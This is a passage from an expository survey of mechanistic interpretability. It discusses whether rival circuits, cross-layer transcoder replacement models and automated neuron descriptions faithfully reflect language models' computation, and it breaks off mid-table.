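*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, comes closer to testing whether circuits with different edges work differently. Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits from several models, the largest of which was Pythia-1.4B. In that model, pairs of circuits overlapped by only 38.5% on average when they were for tokens of similar frequency, and by 36.6% when they were for tokens of different frequencies.

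They then tested whether the differences mattered. Edges that the search had selected for only one frequency range did nothing when run alone. When added to the edges common to all the ranges, they improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on the range they were selected for.

Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions on the models themselves. They took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt with rarer or more common tokens. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time. Swaps between prompts with similar token frequencies worked no better. This suggests the models represent the token to copy the same way whether it is rare or common.

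The circuits also apparently use the same procedure, even though their exact connections vary. Earlier research found that transformers copy sequences by combining Previous Token Heads with Induction Heads, two of the classes of heads in the IOI circuit. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism lay in the core that Makou and colleagues found for every frequency range.

Results at the level of whole parts can be misleading, though. The core in Pythia-1.4B was 85 percentage points more accurate when tested by its parts instead of its edges, but testing by parts also keeps connections that the search didn't select. Circuits A and B from GPT-2 small also overlap more when compared by parts than by edges, at 64.2%. But each contains around 70% of the model's parts, and two random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

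Makou and colleagues consider three sources of variation between circuits. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may carry out the same computation, or the model may have several separate pathways. They find support for the first two, and say that only ablating several circuits together could provide specific evidence for separate pathways.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because their different methods probably account for much of the difference in overlap. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap and mainly scored accuracy on a two-way choice under zero ablation. Makou and colleagues used no penalty, compared the whole output distribution when selecting edges, and used resample ablation. One could test whether A and B are also one mechanism by changing the signal that "John" is repeated and seeing whether both circuits respond in the same way.

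### Accepting several explanations

One answer that Méloux and colleagues discuss is explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that several explanations can coexist because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. For example, an account of GPT-2 small in terms of attention heads doesn't conflict with one in terms of neurons.

This doesn't resolve the cases in their experiments. They fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification, and still found explanations with different algorithms, or with the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network might run two algorithms side by side, but then the better explanation is a larger one that includes both.

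They also discuss a pragmatic position, which accepts any explanation that lets people predict or control the model. This works as long as the accepted explanations agree. Circuits A and B give the same answers on the test prompts but might disagree on a prompt with three names. Someone who needs a prediction would then have to choose between them.

### Simplicity, unification and explanatory faithfulness

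In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a good explanation as a compression of the facts that helps people understand them. In a companion paper, they evaluate interpretability methods by their "explanatory virtues", such as simplicity and unification (explaining many things with one account).

Simplicity is a poor tie-breaker here. It slightly favours circuit A over circuit B, but a different random starting point could reverse that. If some loss of accuracy is acceptable, simplicity strongly favours the three-edge circuit, which is probably less like the model's normal computation than circuit A or B. Unification is more helpful, because it makes the circuits that Makou and colleagues found more credible. They contain the same kinds of heads that explain copying in other models.

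Still, these virtues partly concern the person who receives the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say the best explanation depends on that person's concepts and purposes. An engineer making a crude change to a model may need less precision than one who has to guarantee its safety. Such needs are good reasons to use one explanation rather than another, but they aren't evidence that the model works as that explanation describes.

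Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a standard that concerns the model itself, *explanatory faithfulness*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's too. More exactly, if the explanation implies activations $s_i$ at layer $i$ and the model has activations $x_i$, then $s_i$ should be close to $x_i$ at every layer, for inputs from a given distribution.

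Discarding the repeated name and discarding the name just before "gave" produce the same outputs on the usual prompts, so the two procedures are equally faithful to the model's behaviour. Their intermediate steps differ, so comparing those steps with GPT-2 small's activations could rule one of them out. The activations inside circuits A and B could also be compared with those of the intact model. Both circuits omit about 96% of the edges, so both might match poorly despite their perfect accuracy.

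This improves on matching outputs, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation that people can use. "Discard the repeated name" doesn't imply any particular activations until someone specifies how the model represents "repeated", and the XOR networks show that several ways of specifying this can fit. A complete copy of the model's weights would match every activation but explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures the model has learned. Even if they are right, researchers still need a way to recognize it.

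### Demanding stronger interventions

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares rival explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Likewise, two explanations that pass one kind of test may give different results on another.

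Joshi and colleagues point out that patching experiments often show only that changing some parts of a model is sufficient to change its behaviour. Calling those parts "the mechanism" also implies that they are necessary and that no other parts could do the same job. Joshi and colleagues recommend using both noising and denoising. They regard necessity on a particular prompt as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed while the part changes.

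Neural networks are easier to experiment on than most things scientists study, because one can rerun the same prompt with a single change. A claim such as "without this head, GPT-2 small would have answered 'John'" is therefore fairly easy to check, once someone has decided what should replace the head's output. It is harder to show that an explanation is unique, because one must rule out every alternative of some specified kind.

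Makou and colleagues' swaps show that stronger interventions can be useful. In the small transformers they trained to use two separate mechanisms, edges specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other, whereas the edges for different token frequencies had been largely interchangeable. But Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms with perfect scores on interchange interventions, so stronger tests reduce the number of competing explanations but may still leave more than one.

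### Claiming less

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish between *ontological faithfulness* and *instrumental adequacy*. An explanation is ontologically faithful if it describes the model's real structures and mechanisms. It is instrumentally adequate if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model, whether or not it describes those mechanisms correctly.

For example, BERT, an older language model from Google, may make little use of the part-of-speech information in its activations. A simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from those activations with over 97% accuracy, so people often say that BERT represents parts of speech. But when researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed.

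Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A modest claim about circuit A would be that its edges are enough to choose the right name on the tested prompts under zero ablation. The experiment supports this, and circuit B's existence doesn't contradict it.

A narrower claim is less useful, since people usually want an explanation to hold beyond the tested prompts. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model, for example, needs the change to work on prompts that nobody has tried. Joshi and colleagues raise this objection to a purely pragmatic approach. Passing a test supports a broader conclusion only if researchers have ruled out explanations that would also pass it but fail elsewhere, so even an instrumental claim needs some evidence against rivals.

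### What remains of "the true reasoning process"

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process. Do rival circuits mean that there is no such process?

GPT-2 small performs one definite computation when it processes a prompt, and researchers can inspect every number in it. But the full computation is too long to be an explanation, so any explanation has to leave things out, and the phrase "the true reasoning process" doesn't specify which things. Researchers have to choose the level of detail, the range of prompts and the amount of error they will accept. Even after they fix these, more than one explanation may qualify, as in the XOR networks.

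Faithfulness can still be a matter of fact once researchers have made these choices. But they can't assume that a faithful explanation is the only one, or that two different explanations must conflict. Jain and Wallace argued that two attention maps for the same prediction can't both identify the words responsible. Two circuits, however, can both be correct if each describes part of a larger mechanism. If two explanations assign incompatible roles to the same head on the same prompt, at least one of them is wrong.

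## Does a replacement model compute as the original does?

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs consists of parts of the original model. A replacement model swaps some of those parts for substitutes trained to imitate them, so it might reach the right answer by a method the original doesn't use. When Anthropic perturbed one of its replacement models and the original in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but much less similar many layers later.

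### How circuit tracing works

Anthropic published its method, circuit tracing, in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a transformer's MLPs because a single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. They use a transcoder, a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

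$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell) \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared prediction error and penalises active features.

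Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small 18-layer research model. The largest transcoder for the small model has 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token. When they replaced the small model's MLPs with this transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better.

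Small errors in one layer affect the next, so Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact copy, called a local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's at each token, and add these differences back as constants called error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each token) and the divisors in the model's rescaling steps.

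With all this fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

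### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but the error terms guarantee this however bad the transcoder is. Even if the transcoder always predicted zero, the outputs would match, because the error terms would supply every MLP's entire output.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function near one point but can diverge further away. The first-order Taylor approximation of $x^2$ around $x = 1$ is $2x - 1$. Both equal 1 at that point. At $x = 1.1$, $x^2$ is 1.21 and the approximation is 1.20, but at $x = 3$ they are 9 and 5.

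The comparison makes the replacement model look somewhat better than it is. A Taylor approximation has the right value and the right slope at its starting point, so it responds correctly to very small changes, whereas the error terms give the replacement model only the right value. In the extreme case, with the transcoder that always predicts zero, the imitation MLPs wouldn't respond to changes at all.

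### The replacement score and the graph completeness score

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error terms. For both, they first take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths without error terms. The graph completeness score is the average, across nodes, of the share of a node's direct input that comes from tokens or features.

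Consider a graph with one token, one feature and one output. The output gets 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error term. The feature gets half its input from the token and half from another error term. The only path from the token to the output runs through the feature, so the replacement score is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give an explicit formula for graph completeness:

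$$\text{graph completeness} = \frac{\sum_v b_v f_v}{\sum_v b_v}$$

The sum runs over the features and the output, since tokens and error terms have no inputs to explain. $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from error terms, and $b_v$ is the node's influence on the output, with the output itself counted as 1. In the example, the output has $f = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, while the feature has $f = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$:

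$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.67$$

Graph completeness is higher than the replacement score here because it gives partial credit to a node that is only half explained.

This is not circuit completeness. Computing graph completeness involves no ablation, and a graph can score well even if the original works differently.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

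| Replacement model | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large gap in the replacement score probably comes from the length of the paths. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence free of error with the cross-layer transcoder and 78% with per-layer transcoders, the full paths keep $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both are close to the reported scores, though the lengths and the scores come from different prompts. So a cross-layer transcoder can get a much better replacement score just by taking fewer steps, whether or not the original model does.

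Readers also usually see only part of a graph. For another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning it to 55 nodes, at the default setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and a 27-node version scored 0.58. The paper's simplified diagrams leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

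### Transcoders that take shortcuts

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where fewer steps may be a fault. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so if the original model really works this way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it.

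Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a network whose mechanism they knew because they had set its weights by hand. The network computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Its eight working features all read the raw inputs and served as a lookup table, with four of them covering the four input combinations that make the expression true. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and their second-layer features did read the XOR results.

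Because the reconstruction was perfect, there would be no error terms, and both graph scores would be 1. The lookup table would even meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness on these inputs, since the activations match after every layer, although it misrepresents which activations cause which.

Lange and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty on active features, which depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers therefore incurs roughly $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would incur four times the penalty. They suggest adding up the penalty layer by layer instead, though a reader who tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

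Lange and colleagues' evidence from real language models is less certain. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Per-layer transcoders have features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features contribute to the answer. Turning them down changed the answer to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence that Lange and colleagues made up. The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggests that the model simply looks up the memorised text. Lange and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer account could be right.

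Per-layer transcoders can take shortcuts too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah made 5% of the training examples the same list, three 1s followed by 0s. The transcoder then learned a feature that activates only on this list, although the original network doesn't treat the list differently from any other. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it activates one feature instead of three.

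### What the graphs leave out about attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. Presumably it did so because "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time. The researchers say this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

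The John and Mary prompt would probably be another example. A graph might show that the "Mary" in the prompt leads to the "Mary" in the output, but it would have no edges showing how the S-Inhibition Heads turn attention away from "John".

Neither graph score would reveal the omission, because both count influence as explained even when it passes through a frozen attention pattern. Researchers at OpenMOSS have since built replacement models that also swap the attention layers for more readable parts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

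### Disturbing both models in the same way

Two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the original model and the local replacement model respond to changes. They call agreement between these responses mechanistic faithfulness. They perturbed the activations at a single token in both models and measured how later activations shifted in each. They did this along a random direction, along the direction that a feature reads, or by changing an earlier feature.

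One layer later, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew as the disturbance passed through more layers, and the error in the shift's size grew faster than the error in its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors cause this, because the original model's rescaling steps would normally limit a disturbance's growth.

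Larger transcoders matched the original model's top token more often but were slightly less faithful in this test. Choosing a transcoder by how often it matches the top token would therefore favor one that responds slightly less like the original.

In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs themselves by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. The influence that the graph assigned to a pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is a good result, but with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, so only the indirect effects provide a test. The comparison also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative.

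Tests of particular explanations were more impressive but less strict. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for the final 6 in "36" made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit but ends as if the model had added 9 and 9. Reversing those for the 9 in "59" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning. In tests like this, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, often by more than was needed to switch them off, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They describe this validation as "very coarse".

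### Reconstruction and replacement can disagree

Researchers train transcoders to reconstruct MLP outputs, but their goal is a good replacement. In their paper on *CLT-Forge*, a software library for cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) call reconstruction error a proxy for the replacement score. They got unstable results when they trained on the replacement score directly.

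In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base that differ in how they decide which features are active. Three of them use TopK, which keeps the most strongly activated features up to a set number. Over 100 prompts, their average scores were:

| How active features are chosen | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained | Replacement score | Graph completeness |
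|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU threshold | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last transcoder, proposed by Zhuo and colleagues, is best on every measure. But the JumpReLU transcoder has the worst reconstruction and the second-best replacement score. They attribute that score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error terms.

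In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) replaced each MLP with a pruned copy that keeps only its most active neurons at each token, and corrected the copy's output with one learned linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned copies reconstructed the MLP outputs much worse than transcoders did, but kept the model's final probabilities closer to the original's. The same pattern held in other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

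The comparison may favour the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match final probabilities, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction alone. It also measures fidelity rather than the replacement score for graphs, on which one family of transcoders did better than the neurons at practical sizes and another did not.

### Are transcoder features neurons in disguise?

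Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In 13 publicly available transcoders, neuron features were a minority of all features but typically accounted for about half or more of the feature activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

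They then compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, which the error terms do not measure. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, and all other features together gave about 0.05.

This figure is hard to compare with the much better 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues measured, because the two come from different models and a Jacobian covers every possible direction of change, including ones that rarely occur. Olah, who proposed training transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian, thinks a perfect match would be undesirable. Real neurons take part in several features at once, so some of the MLP's Jacobian reflects this sharing rather than the computation to be explained.

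Retraining gave similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In nearly every configuration, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared. If the other features described the MLP's real mechanism, one might expect more of them to reappear.

The neuron features themselves seem to affect the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the ones that correspond to a known set of arithmetic neurons lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This fits the earlier finding that circuits of neurons can be about as small and faithful as circuits of features, and it raises the question of what the transcoder adds.

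Transcoder features can be more specific than neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. These features may be useful labels for what the text contains even if the MLP doesn't compute with them. Most of the study concerns per-layer transcoders, and the faithfulness comparison covers only very small changes. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, which Shabalin and Piotrowski treat as preliminary evidence that those long-range connections are unfaithful.

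### Is agreement under perturbation better evidence than fidelity?

Perturbations can reveal that a replacement model computes differently from the original even when their outputs match. Lange and colleagues' lookup table matches the original network's output on all 16 inputs. But if someone erases the XOR results between the two layers, the original network can no longer identify the expression as true, while the lookup table would still give the right answer because it never used those results.

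A reader of Lange and colleagues' post suggested trying inputs other than the 16 on which the transcoder was trained, and said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about such inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication. Interrupting the models partway through the calculation might distinguish them, even though no choice of inputs would. The difference in method matters to anyone who plans to edit the model, because an edit also interrupts the calculation.

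Perturbation tests share some weaknesses with ablation tests, since the result depends on what one changes and by how much. Freezing attention in both models also removes a possible source of disagreement. Even when the models agree under one kind of change, more than one mechanism can remain possible, as with Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks.

Agreement under perturbation also comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted for faithfulness, and it depends on how many layers separate the features. An attribution graph is fairly good evidence that one feature influences another a layer or two later. Researchers need to intervene on a chain that runs through most of the model before they rely on it.

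## Can a description of a neuron or feature predict its activity?

People can read an attribution graph only because someone has labelled its nodes, for example as "Denmark" or "lists of present-tense verbs". Researchers usually test such a label by giving it to a language model and asking it to predict when the neuron or feature will activate. This is forward simulation applied to one part of a model. The labels help with the prediction, but neurons with high-scoring labels often activate on words that don't fit the label. A label can also correctly describe when a neuron activates but be wrong about what it does.

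### Describe, simulate, correlate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They applied it to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. There are three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description of what they have in common.
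2. GPT-4 then works from the description alone and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts.
3. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average over all tokens, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

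Take a feature discussed in a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, which activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose someone describes it simply as "the word 'stop'", and the text is "don't stop until they stop". With invented activations, and each word counted as one token:

| Token | don't | stop | until | they | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
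| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 1 and 4. The products of the deviations add up to $4 + 24 + 4 + 4 - 6 = 30$, and the squared deviations add up to 20 and 120, so

$$r = \frac{30}{\sqrt{20 \times 120}} \approx 0.61$$

A description that mentioned "don't" would lead to a prediction of 10 on only the first "stop", and would score 1. The prediction is twice the real activation, but this doesn't lower the score because correlation ignores scale.

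GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's post of the same title, more than 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer. In the same layer, Bills and colleagues searched for directions in activation space that were easy to describe, and these averaged 0.718. The low scores were therefore probably due in part to describing single neurons, and most later work describes features instead.

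### Predicting when a neuron fires without knowing what it does

OpenAI mentions a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The description "full stops" predicts its activations equally well in both cases, so the simulation score can't show which function the neuron has. OpenAI concedes that even high-scoring descriptions may fail on unusual text, since they are "simply describing a correlation".

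Bills and colleagues also had a test that involves the model's output, which they called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the output moved. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x, \hat{a}),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x, \mu),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

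Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $m(x, \hat{a})$ is its output with the simulated activations, $m(x, \mu)$ is its output with the neuron fixed at its mean, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than mean ablation. The test took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable proxy.

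Ablation scoring gives more weight to errors that affect the output, but it wouldn't show what the full-stop neuron is for. Perfect predictions of its activations score 1 whether later layers use those activations for capital letters or for counting.

### Testing the descriptions that had scored well

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counted roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and checked 300 of them.

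In their first test, they looked for two kinds of error. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted a description and put each into a sentence, and then checked whether the neuron activated. To find false negatives, they collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

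On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons (recall). GPT-4's descriptions still did far better than descriptions paired with random neurons. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues had claimed only that the best descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations.

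How could a description score 0.8 or more and still be wrong so often? Huang and colleagues blame the excerpts used for scoring. There were ten per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the other five. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is

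$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

and the description will almost always get a perfect score. The same thing would happen to "the word 'stop'" in the earlier example if every top excerpt said "don't stop" and no random excerpt contained the word. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises most evaluations for a similar reason. They look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall and ignores precision.

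The second test used interchange interventions to check whether the neurons had the causal role that their descriptions suggested. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from that prompt into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". Huang and colleagues tested descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places, and changed groups of neurons as well as single ones. On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons, though those for numbers had somewhat more.

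Huang and colleagues found much larger effects with a simpler method, which ranked neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts. So knowing when a neuron activates can help to find neurons that affect the model's behaviour, provided that the knowledge is accurate for the task. Even then, they had to change hundreds of neurons, and they found no task where changing just one altered the model's behaviour.

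Some of the descriptions were also too vague to test cleanly. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of all the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language.

### Yes-or-no tests

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions with yes-or-no questions instead of having a model predict exact activations. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is inactive on nearly all text, so they argue that a description should mainly separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and an excerpt, and judges whether the feature activates anywhere in the excerpt. In *fuzzing*,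 some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the feature activates on them. Both tests include plenty of text on which the feature is inactive, so an overly broad description can lose points.

Detection and fuzzing are also cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the estimated cost for 100,000 features was \$588 for detection, \$676 for fuzzing and at least \$3,600 for simulation. To compare the scores with human judgments, Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

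A description can score differently on different tests. A description such as "the word 'stop'", which names the right tokens but not the right context, can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

### Getting a high score without reading the description

If a test measures how much a description helps, nobody should be able to do well on it without the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) found that it is possible to do well without the description on several widely used test datasets.

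Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests, and Chen examined how the test items were built for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The excerpts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, because the software crops the text around it. In the other excerpts, the software puts its marks elsewhere. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models given the descriptions reached 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, but a rule that uses only the number of marks depends less on the reconstruction and still reached 0.969.

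The data from Bills and colleagues has a different flaw. For each neuron, the file lists the five excerpts with the strongest activations first. Chen tested a rule that predicts activity on every token of those five excerpts and none elsewhere. Over 400 neurons, the rule had an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule. But knowing which excerpts are the top five is enough to beat GPT-4's score, even without knowing which words matter.

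The language models in the Neuronpedia tests mostly didn't follow the ninth-token cue when it pointed to the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such cases per model. A small network that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's excerpts gives clearer evidence of a scorer taking these shortcuts. It scored 0.526 with descriptions, while the same design trained without them scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On ordinary text cut at random points, the score of the version with descriptions fell to 0.193.

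Chen also found that descriptions still help when random cuts remove the position cue. On these cuts, a commercial model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. Its score for the same features on Neuronpedia's excerpts was 0.478, though those excerpts also differ in length and in the mix of active and inactive text. The features ranked in a fairly similar order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. These results suggest that the shortcuts make the level of a score hard to interpret, but Chen did not show that they change which features score best.

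### Scores that change with the sample

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a feature keeps its score when someone repeats the test with slightly different choices. They used features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. For each test they calculated a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. By their standard, anything below 0.5 is poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

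| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
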